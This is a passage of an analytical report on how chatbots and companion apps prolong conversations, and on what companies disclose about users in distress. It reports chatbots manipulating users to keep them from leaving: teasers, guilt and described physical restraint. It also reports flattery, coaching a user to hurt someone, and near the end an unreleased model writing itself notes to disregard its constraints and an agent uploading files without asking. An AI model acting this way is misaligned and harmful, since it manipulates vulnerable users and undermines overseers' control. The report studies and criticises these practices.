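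Separation also can't remove bias from the ratings themselves. A team with no growth target will still get flattery if it trains on thumbs-up clicks and gives them too much weight. Lange accepts a version of this objection, acknowledging that in commercial chatbots the engagement measure is closely tied to what training optimises, so the safeguards will work only if engineers find a way to decouple the two. Lange concludes that if they cannot, the company must stop the conflicted activity. Taken strictly, that would forbid letting retention shape a chatbot's behaviour at all. Such a rule would have a serious drawback, because people also leave when a chatbot is simply bad, and the staff who design its behaviour need to know that. A milder rule would let those staff see the usage figures but not judge their work by them.

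The written record of reasons might be the most useful of Lange's measures. For HH, it would show how much the daily return figure counted in the release decision. OpenAI's post-mortem does not mention the figure's role, and the public knows about it only because four employees talked to a newspaper.

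## Product features that prolong conversations

A company can change how long people talk to its chatbot without changing the model. It can adjust what the app remembers, when it sends notifications, which voices and characters it offers, and what happens when someone tries to leave.

Designers call some of these choices dark patterns, meaning that they deceive or manipulate people in ways that may undermine their autonomy or well-being. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists 37 that could occur in chatbots. The researchers collected patterns from earlier research on websites, games and social media, kept the ones that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. The list therefore classifies possible designs and does not measure how common they are. The researchers had found no chatbot that made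 people pay to avoid losing something they already had, for example, though that pattern is on the list. They also count a pattern even if nobody intended it, because a language model can produce manipulative text that no designer wrote.

### Closing questions and teasers

Many chatbot answers end with a question or an offer, such as to draft the email the user just asked about. These endings are often useful, because people don't always know what to ask next and a question can bring out a detail that improves the answer. They also give the user a reason to send another message, which may only require typing "yes". Joshi and colleagues found this practice in both ChatGPT and Claude and compare it to the endless scrolling of social media. They also show a ChatGPT answer that ended with a teaser, offering to reveal something if the user wanted to know. A teaser is harder to defend as help,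 since the answer could have included the information.

On 16 March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Two weeks earlier, it had updated the same model to remove "unnecessary dead ends" that interrupt the flow of conversation. The earlier update may have encouraged the teasers, but OpenAI does not explain where they came from. Each extra reply costs money, so teasers would be profitable only if they also made people more likely to return.

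A chatbot's closing questions can be a burden for people who use it for emotional support. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults for *Engagement-Optimized Care*, all of whom already used chatbots this way at least once a week. Eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. One participant complained that every chat "ends with a series of questions". Another ordered the chatbot to stop asking, and it sent another message saying it wouldn't bother them. A woman in distress said that the continued questions made her "spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist afterwards resolved the problem. Sessions in the diaries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours.

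The same people valued the chatbots. Several had given up therapy because of the cost, and some found it easier to be open with a chatbot than to burden a friend. They knew many of the risks but kept using the chatbots because they had no better option.

Vecchione and colleagues suggest that companies engineer these endings to make users hesitate, but interviews with users can't establish what companies intended. A chatbot answers every message, including a goodbye, so the user never gets the last word even if nobody planned that. The sample was also small and self-selected, so the study is good evidence of how these features feel but can't show how many users struggle with them.

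### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer a better test, because a user who says goodbye clearly wants to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three real-world datasets. The share was higher in longer conversations and passed 50% in some of the longest, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

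The researchers then audited six popular companion apps, running 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper's abstract describes these 1,200 goodbyes as "real farewells", although only the apps' replies were real. Two of the researchers labelled each reply and agreed almost every time.

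| App | Replies with a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. With Flourish, it would be 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies complained that the user was leaving too soon. Some implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something worth staying for (16%), described physically holding the user back (13%) or ignored the goodbye (3%).

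Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the other five apps often tried to keep users because of training, developers' instructions or something else. Chai did this least often, although it had earlier published work on choosing replies that keep users talking. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a possessive reply may have been part of a role that users enjoy. That explanation fits Replika less well, because Replika offers a single companion that the company presents as caring.

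To test whether such replies prolong conversations, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Everyone then had to say goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

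| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the companion | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

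All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the plain goodbye did. The hint had the largest effect, with an average of 3.60 messages compared with 0.23 for the plain goodbye. The paper's headline claim that such tactics increase engagement by up to 14 times comes from this comparison. The hint kept people in the conversation for 82 extra seconds.

Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it.

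A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation, and it made people stay longer in both cases, with the same effect. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 with the hint and 51 without it, while expected enjoyment was about 57 either way. Guilt may still matter in a relationship that has lasted for months, which an experiment with a single conversation can't test.

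The multiple of 14 is large partly because almost nobody answers a plain goodbye. The researchers also paid the participants and told them when to say goodbye, so they were not leaving a conversation they had chosen to have. The researchers did not measure whether participants would have come back the next day, which matters more to a company than another minute and a half. The ratings in the last column are still worrying, because restraint and pleading put people off but the hint, which kept them longest, did not. A company that reacted only to complaints would remove the first two and keep the hint, which is much like ChatGPT's teasers.

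### Memory, personality and voice

ChatGPT can carry information from one conversation into later ones. In June 2026, OpenAI upgraded this memory so that it updates automatically, and let users review what it holds or go back to the older system, according to the company's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Memory saves users from having to explain the same allergy or work project twice. It also makes switching to a rival's chatbot harder, since the new chatbot initially has no information about the user.

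Users can also choose a personality. ChatGPT offers several base styles, with separate controls for warmth and emoji use. These options can satisfy both people who want a brisk assistant and people who want a friendly one, and may keep customers who would leave over a colder default. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) recounts that OpenAI partially restored the previous model within 24 hours after users objected to GPT-5's tone. A warmth setting also lets users who are becoming dependent choose the warmest option.

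On Character.ai, a user can type in a name, even a celebrity's, and the app's tools will fill in a profile, a photo and a voice. People use such characters for fiction and play, which isn't sinister in itself, but a character that someone has shaped over months is difficult to replace. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed a man who had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT. He said that OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o had "lobotomized" her, and when he tried to recreate her on another service, he got "a xerox of a Xerox". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite protests from users like him, which is some evidence that it does not put attachment above everything else.

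*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs that users had provided and found that conversations lasted more than twice as long on average after either side expressed romantic interest. They lasted more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These correlations do not show that the messages prolonged the conversations, because people who are already attached to a chatbot talk to it more and also get more romantic messages.

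Voice helps people who are driving, cooking or unable to type easily, and it makes it easier to keep talking. OpenAI introduced a more natural voice model, GPT-Live, in July 2026. By 10 November voice use had nearly doubled, according to the company's Chinese-language release notes, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026). Some of that increase may come from typed conversations moving to speech or from growth in the number of users, so it doesn't show whether voice makes people talk for longer.

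### Unprompted messages and notifications

Until recently, chatbots only responded to users' messages. In June 2026, ChatGPT gained scheduled tasks, which can send reminders, repeat a request at set times, or watch a topic and report news about it (Sood, 2026, *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day*). Subscribers could have three to 15 active tasks, depending on their plan. In August, OpenAI gave free users three, each running at most once a day.

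The user sets up these tasks and decides what they are for. OpenAI's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, let the software decide more of the timing. Since late October, some American subscribers to the expensive Pro plan have been able to text their dot, which will also "text you proactively" with updates that may be relevant. In the health feature, a dot might suggest another time for a workout that conflicts with a meeting.

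Notifications fit the business model best of all the features here, because they can start new visits instead of lengthening old ones. Someone who uses ChatGPT two days a week would become a daily user by opening an alert every morning, even if ChatGPT generated perhaps one short reply a day for them. Alerts could therefore produce the kind of growth in daily users that OpenAI wanted in its Code Orange, whether they were useful or trivial.

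Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a related beta feature for Pro users that predicts their next message. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion, but the user still has to send it. Programmers will probably like this because many of their instructions are routine. In a conversation about loneliness, the same feature would spare the person from having to think of something to say, which is one of the moments when they might stop.

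### Paid intimacy and streaks

Companion apps charge for closeness more directly. Joshi and colleagues cite a complaint that a Replika companion sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user could not open, and suggested that maybe someday they would "upgrade to the pro version together". Replika also rewards people for logging in on consecutive days. They can spend the rewards on clothes or furniture for the companion, or on changing its personality.

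Adults may want romantic role-play, and a company can reasonably charge for it as it would for any entertainment. Streaks, which other apps also use, can help someone keep up a habit. The selfies are a problem because the companion makes the sales pitch itself, to someone who may be in love with it. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for manipulative designs that human-like products make possible. Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies never mention the user's bond with a chatbot when promoting an upgrade, though companies could still sell the upgrade.

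### Break reminders and limits for teenagers

Some features are meant to shorten use. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced break reminders to ask users during long sessions whether it is a good time to stop. Joshi and colleagues object to the reminder's buttons. "Keep chatting" is large and black, while the other choice is plain text that reads "This was helpful", which few users would recognize as a way out of the conversation. The reminder still interrupts the session, and users can close the app at any time, but a company that wanted people to take the break would surely have made the button for leaving the prominent one.

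Anthropic also offers break reminders, along with a dashboard called Reflect (Bonifacic, 2026, *How To use Claude's Reflect dashboard*). In July 2026, OpenAI added break reminders for teenagers, age-prediction software and more parental controls (Priyadarshini, 2026, *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*). Since October 2025, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave have discouraged language that could add to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Since December 2025, they have also required the models to refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17.

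Nobody appears to have published a test of whether ChatGPT's reminders reduce use. In October 2026 OpenAI said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% go on for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but without matching figures from before July, they can't show that the reminders made a difference. The average can also be low even if some teenagers are heavy users. If one teenager in 50 spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, that would add only 3.6 minutes to the average. OpenAI could test the reminders' effect by withholding them from a random group of adults for a few weeks and comparing how long that group and the others stayed.

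*Worth the Wait?* (2026) offers indirect evidence on how a little friction affects chatbot use. It analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare answers from different models. About 23% of visitors asked a second question. When the first answers took about 2.7 times as long as expected, that share fell by roughly 2 percentage points, with no clear change in whether people returned within a week. These results may not apply to break reminders, because waiting for an answer differs from being told to take a break, and people who come to compare models are unlikely to be attached to one. If reminders do work similarly, companies could add them at little commercial cost, but they would do little for someone who comes back every night.

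### Telling a retention feature from a helpful one

An outsider can see what a feature does but usually not why the company built it, so *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, judges only the text. It counts something as a hook if the user's request did not call for it and it prolongs the chat, gives the user a reason to come back or deepens emotional reliance. Its examples include cliffhangers, remarks that make users feel guilty for being away, and invitations to return that aren't tied to a concrete task. By this standard, withholding the last ingredient of a recipe is a hook, but offering to turn the recipe into a shopping list probably isn't. The test also counts "I'm always here for you" as a hook, though this case is less clear because the sentence may comfort a frightened person at 3 a.m. but may also keep them from ringing a friend.

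User control is another clue to whether a feature is meant to help. A company should still have a reason to offer a helpful feature if users can easily switch it off and it stays off. Memory and scheduled tasks give users a fair amount of control, since they can inspect what the chatbot remembers and set up the tasks themselves. The people who told a chatbot to stop asking questions and got another reply did not have that control.

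Joshi and colleagues argue that when some platforms show a pattern and others don't, design choices are probably part of the cause, even if the model wrote the words. The difference between Flourish and PolyBuzz supports their argument, but it doesn't show whether anyone at PolyBuzz wanted clingy goodbyes or merely failed to remove them. Vecchione and colleagues think companies should answer for effects they could foresee, whatever they intended. That is a sensible basis for holding a company responsible now that De Freitas and colleagues have published their results, though it doesn't establish the company's intent.

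The best evidence of a feature's purpose would be the metric the company used to judge it. When OpenAI cut back ChatGPT's teasers, it could have seen within weeks whether people sent fewer messages and returned less often. If both numbers fell and OpenAI kept the change anyway, publishing them would do more than any statement of principle to support its claim that it does not optimise for time spent.

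## What companies publish about use and harm

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published three estimates that are the closest thing to a public count of chatbot users in trouble. Most other company figures describe what people use chatbots for. Companies produce both kinds of figures by running automated classifiers over chat logs and publish only the totals, so the figures' value depends on what the company chose to count and how often its classifiers make mistakes.

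### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives each estimate as a share of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week and as a share of messages. The last column below follows Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* in applying the share of people to the 800 million who then used ChatGPT weekly.

| What the classifiers looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
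|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The suicide row mixes two definitions, because its share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. Between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people are in at least one row.

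The share of people who showed signs of psychosis or mania over a year must be between 0.07%, if the same people showed them every week, and about 3.6%, if they were different people each week. OpenAI could find the yearly figure by following accounts over time, but it has published only the weekly one.

OpenAI also did not give the dates of the conversations, the sample size, or any breakdown by age, country or amount of use. The estimates cover people who show signs of a problem, whatever its cause, and do not separate those who were ill before using ChatGPT from those who became ill while using it.

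The share of messages gives a rough idea of how much evidence there is for each case. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% is 1.75 million messages a week, or about three for each of the 560,000 people. Because the published shares are rounded, the average could be anywhere from one and a half to five. Whether a person counts as showing signs of psychosis may therefore depend on how a classifier labels a few messages.

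### How a classifier estimate goes wrong

A classifier can miss a true case or flag someone who isn't one. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million users it would produce these results:

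| | True cases | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only about one healthy user in a thousand, but there are so many more healthy users that only 39% of the users it flags are true cases. It flags 0.16% of users, more than twice the true figure. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

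A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them:

True prevalence = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which gives back 0.07%. But the correction works only if the specificity is known very precisely. In the next table, the raw rate stays at 0.163% and the sensitivity at 90%, and only the assumed specificity changes.

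| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.170% |
| 99.95% | 0.126% |
| 99.90% | 0.070% |
| 99.85% | 0.014% |

A difference of 0.14 percentage points in specificity changes the corrected figure twelvefold. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 90% to 70% would raise the figure only from 0.07% to 0.09%.

Measuring specificity that well takes a lot of work. If reviewers ran the classifier on 100,000 people known to be healthy and found 100 false alarms, sampling error would still leave the corrected prevalence between about 0.05% and 0.09%. It takes less work for clinicians to read a sample of the flagged conversations and estimate what share are real cases. This corrects most of the error in the estimate but leaves out the missed cases, which in this example are one in every 14,000 unflagged users.

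OpenAI has not published the false-positive or false-negative rate of the classifiers behind its estimates. It also did not state whether 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged or a figure corrected for classifier errors. If it is the raw share, at most 0.07% of users were flagged wrongly, so the specificity must be at least 99.93%. The true figure could then be between almost zero and 0.08% if the sensitivity is 90%, or as high as 0.14% if the sensitivity is 50%. The estimate may therefore be too high or too low, and outsiders can't tell which.

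False alarms can also make heavy users seem more distressed than other users, even when they are not. Suppose that a single flagged message is enough to flag a user, and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.004% of harmless messages. A healthy person who sends 25 messages a week then has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, and one who sends 250 has a 1% chance. A company that wanted to know whether frequent use harms people would have to adjust for this before comparing heavy and light users.

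### Better replies, but no new count

Most of OpenAI's October 2025 announcement was about how ChatGPT replied to people in distress. The company estimated that the updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines than the 15 August version of GPT-5 did. It did not publish the starting rate, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

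OpenAI's test scores also improved sharply. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and delusions, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. But according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, engineers built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that existing models were handling badly. This helps find faults but exaggerates progress, because a new model of equal ability will usually do better on cases chosen for an older model's failures. Some of the rise from 27% is probably real, since OpenAI trained the model on this problem, but the size of the rise is a poor measure of how much the model improved.

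Clinicians also judged that the updated model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the area. This is better evidence because clinicians have relevant training. They agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ about what a chatbot should say to someone in crisis.

Platformer hoped OpenAI would release updated figures within six months or a year, to see whether the changes had reduced the problems it was tracking. OpenAI does not appear to have published new prevalence estimates since. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) contains only test results. In long simulated conversations, safe responses "improved by 50%" in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases about harming others. It doesn't give the starting scores, so the 50% could mean a rise from, say, 40 to 60 or from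 40 to 90.

The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks. Each note records that a model flagged a concern about a user, so OpenAI could easily publish the number of accounts that have one. The count would include false alarms, but readers could follow it from month to month.

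If the percentages from October 2025 still hold, ChatGPT's 1 billion weekly users now include 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning. If OpenAI's safeguards have worked, the number of users who show signs of emotional attachment may well be lower. The number with signs of suicidal planning might not change, because better replies don't stop people from being in despair when they start a conversation. A count of people who got worse after a conversation would be more useful for judging the product than a count of people in distress.

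OpenAI has tried something close to that. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company's models searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, then looked for anything ChatGPT had done to cause it. The search covered only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer until the user told it to stop. In another, it coached someone who wanted to make a girl cry, and the user grew more anxious while waiting for her to respond.

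Sheahan gives examples and this relative rate, but not the share of conversations in which users' moods worsened. Because the method starts by searching for worsening moods, it would also miss harm to users whose moods improve. Someone may grow happier with every message while ChatGPT encourages them in a grand delusion, or while they become dependent on its company.

### What the October 2026 usage data contain

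OpenAI publishes far more about ordinary use. Version 3.0 of OpenAI Signals, released on 26 October 2026, is a set of 24 spreadsheets covering July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that a language model sorted 1 million messages from each month by topic and purpose. Practical guidance was the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1% of messages, and writing had dropped to 21.4%. The share of messages related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the period.

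The last of these matters for the question of harm because it means ChatGPT has become a more personal product, but the published topics are too broad to show how personal. OpenAI's documentation for the first version shows that its classifier had a separate label for relationships and personal reflection. The spreadsheets merge that label with greetings, chitchat, games and role-play into one topic, "self-expression", so a rise in the topic could come from lonely people confiding in ChatGPT or from people playing word games.

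None of the labels covers distress, delusion or dependence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) reports that the same release sorts messages into 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, which shows that the company can sort conversations in fine detail when it chooses to. The gap isn't a flaw in the work of OpenAI's economists, because they designed Signals to show how people adopt AI, and it does that well.

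According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, the sample covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but no workplace accounts, and includes only people who gave their age as 18 or over. It also excludes anyone who has deleted their account or refused to let OpenAI train on their data. The last two exclusions respect users' wishes, but they could hide harm, because people who delete their accounts after a bad experience drop out of the data, and people who discuss painful subjects may be more likely to refuse training.

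Signals counts messages rather than people, so it can't show how use varies between people. To assess dependence, researchers would need to know whether a topic accounts for, say, 2% of messages because everyone raises it occasionally or because a few people talk about nothing else.

*ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) describes two privacy protections. OpenAI adds a little random noise to every figure so nobody can tell whether a particular message was in the sample, and it withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer messages. At the rates from October 2025, a monthly sample of a million messages would contain about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania, 300 with signs of heightened attachment and 500 with signs of suicidal thinking. The psychosis or mania count would be at the limit, and the other two would exceed it. OpenAI could therefore add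 at least two of its three distress measures to Signals, as worldwide monthly totals, without changing the sample or the rule.

Readers would still have to be careful with trends. Version 3.0 increased the monthly sample from 300,000 messages and revised the earlier months, so its figures don't exactly match those in previous releases. A long series on distress would need a fixed method, or at least a few months in which OpenAI used both the old and new methods.

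### The first report on teenagers

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use, which averaged under 15 minutes a day. According to Geo News, OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working.

The company did not report how soon conversations end without a reminder, so the reminders may have a large effect or none. If conversations in which the reminder appears would otherwise last another seven minutes on average, and are equally likely to end at any moment, about half would stop within five minutes anyway.

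OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. A single homework question is enough to be counted, so the figure can include a teenager who spends the rest of the week confiding in ChatGPT about an eating disorder.

The figures reported in the press cover time, breaks and schoolwork, but not how many teenagers showed signs of distress or how often OpenAI alerted their parents. On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that in its tests of more than a dozen accounts, alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or never. OpenAI responded that linking a parent's account can take hours and that most of the testing may have finished before the link took effect. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had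 been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. OpenAI could largely settle this disagreement by publishing how many alerts it sends and how long they take.

### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies

Company cooperation has produced much better evidence at least once. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how people use ChatGPT emotionally and how it affects them, and summarised both in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*.

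In one study, a team at OpenAI ran classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, looking for signs of empathy, affection or support. No person read the conversations, and the system kept only the labels. The team also surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they saw ChatGPT and compared their answers with their conversations. An outside researcher can run a survey or, with some effort, collect chat logs, but only the company can link the two for thousands of people going about their normal lives.

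The vast majority of conversations showed no signs of emotional engagement. Even among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages to ChatGPT on a given day, only a small group showed these signs frequently. Members of this group were significantly more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers warned that averages across the platform could miss what was happening to this group.

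In the second study, the MIT team ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults. The team assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants reported how lonely they felt, how much they saw other people, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot, and whether their use had become a problem.

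The engaging voice was no more harmful than the neutral voice or text. People assigned to personal conversations were somewhat lonelier, but at moderate levels of use they were less dependent on the chatbot. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. Brief use of voice was associated with better wellbeing, and long daily use with worse outcomes.

Across the trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day fared worse. Critics of engagement cite this result most, but it is also the weakest. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so the result can't show whether heavier use caused harm. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it compares kinds of use and can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

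OpenAI and MIT Media Lab also note that both studies excluded anyone who reported being under 18, covered only English conversations with people in the United States, and relied partly on self-reports. The four-week trial may have been too short for dependence to develop. It had fewer than 1,000 participants, so at the 0.07% rate OpenAI later estimated for psychosis or mania, it would be expected to include only about 0.7 people with either problem.

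OpenAI published this work a month before it released HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o update. By then it had classifiers that could find signs of emotional dependence in millions of conversations, and evidence that these signs were concentrated in a small group of users, whom averages hide. Yet when it compared HH with other versions, it looked at users' approval and how often they returned. Technical difficulty doesn't explain very well why it didn't use the classifiers, since it had already done the hardest part. They were research tools, though, and running them on every test might have taken months to arrange.

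### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic studies its chat logs with a tool called Clio. A language model summarises individual conversations, groups similar ones and describes each group. Staff see only groups large enough to protect users' privacy.

In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic classed 131,484 of about 4.5 million conversations on free and Pro accounts, or 2.9%, as emotional or personal. Most were requests for advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude pushed back against what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. Users tended to sound slightly more positive at the end than at the start.

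Anthropic was careful about that last finding, since a change of tone within one conversation doesn't show that a person is better off a week later. The study did not follow people over time, so it couldn't detect dependence. Claude's users also differ from ChatGPT's, as many are programmers, so the low share of companionship use on Claude is weak evidence about other products.

The second study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), comes closer to measuring harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with a false picture of reality, push them into value judgments that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. They call this disempowerment. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, 1 in 2,100 to distort their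 value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Users gave more favourable ratings to conversations with potential for disempowerment, so a company that trained on those ratings would encourage such conversations. Among rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why. People may have begun to trust Claude with more personal matters, the models may have changed, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

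This is a candid study for a company to publish about its own product. It measures only potential harm, which a model judges from the text, because Anthropic doesn't know what most users did after closing the app.

Anthropic's rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.077%) is hardly comparable with OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, though the figures are close. OpenAI counted people in a week, Anthropic counted conversations, and they were looking for different things. Even for the same problem, counting users and counting conversations could give very different rates. If each user has ten conversations a week, a rate of 0.077% of conversations means that 0.77% of users are affected when no one has more than one bad conversation, but 0.077% when all ten of each affected user's conversations are bad.

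### Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI

The other large companies publish less. Google and Meta announce how many people use their assistants each month, and both describe safety tests when they release models. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, which reports test results, includes a score for sycophancy. Character.AI has described its safety features. When it decided in October 2025 to stop minors from having open-ended chats with its characters, its chief executive put minors at under 10% of its users. None of the four companies appears to have published an estimate of how many users show signs of distress, delusion or dependence.

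Meta has for years published estimates of how often people on Facebook and Instagram see posts that break its rules on suicide and self-injury, so it has experience with this kind of measurement. Those reports don't include private conversations with its AI, which raise harder privacy questions, but the statistical work is similar.

The lack of published data from Character.AI may be the most important gap, because its whole product is conversation with characters. OpenAI and Anthropic can truthfully report that emotional use is a small share of total use, since most of their users come for other things. A companion app has no such majority to lower its figure. Character.AI's rate of heightened attachment could be many times higher than ChatGPT's 0.15%, and nobody outside the company can check.

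The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a team led from Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing, risks and use after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Among the companies discussed here, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The team found companies especially secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

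The team revised the indicators for 2025, which may explain part of the fall. The total score is also a poor guide to openness about harmed users. IBM came first with 95, but it sells mainly to businesses and has no large consumer chatbot that users might become attached to. OpenAI scored below Google, yet it has published estimates of how many of its users are suicidal and Google has not. Character.AI was not among the 13 companies in the index.

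### A register for models but not for users

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI also disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, along with a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing more. According to *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026), an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. In another case, an AI agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, because it needed a page to cite. An analyst quoted by Chan considered the process a step in the right direction, though still internal and voluntary.

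Neither OpenAI nor, as far as is publicly known, any other chatbot company keeps a similar register of harmed users. OpenAI's 2025 estimates give a total for one unspecified week, and most of the individual cases the public can examine have come from reporters and lawsuits.

It would be wrong to publish a person's breakdown in the same detail as a model's misbehavior in training, because a breakdown is private and its causes are usually disputed. A model has no privacy to protect, and engineers can often rerun the test to see what went wrong. But every quarter, a company could publish how many serious reports it received from users, families and its own classifiers, and how many its staff confirmed after reading the conversation. It could also publish the kind of harm and model version involved in each report, and what it changed as a result. None of that requires naming anyone or deciding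 whether the chatbot caused the harm.

When OpenAI announced the framework, it wrote that decisions about the future of AI should rest on evidence that outsiders can "examine for themselves", Chan reports. OpenAI was writing about research on keeping models under control, but the same standard would apply to a claim that ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users have improved by 65%.

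## Why companies disclose little

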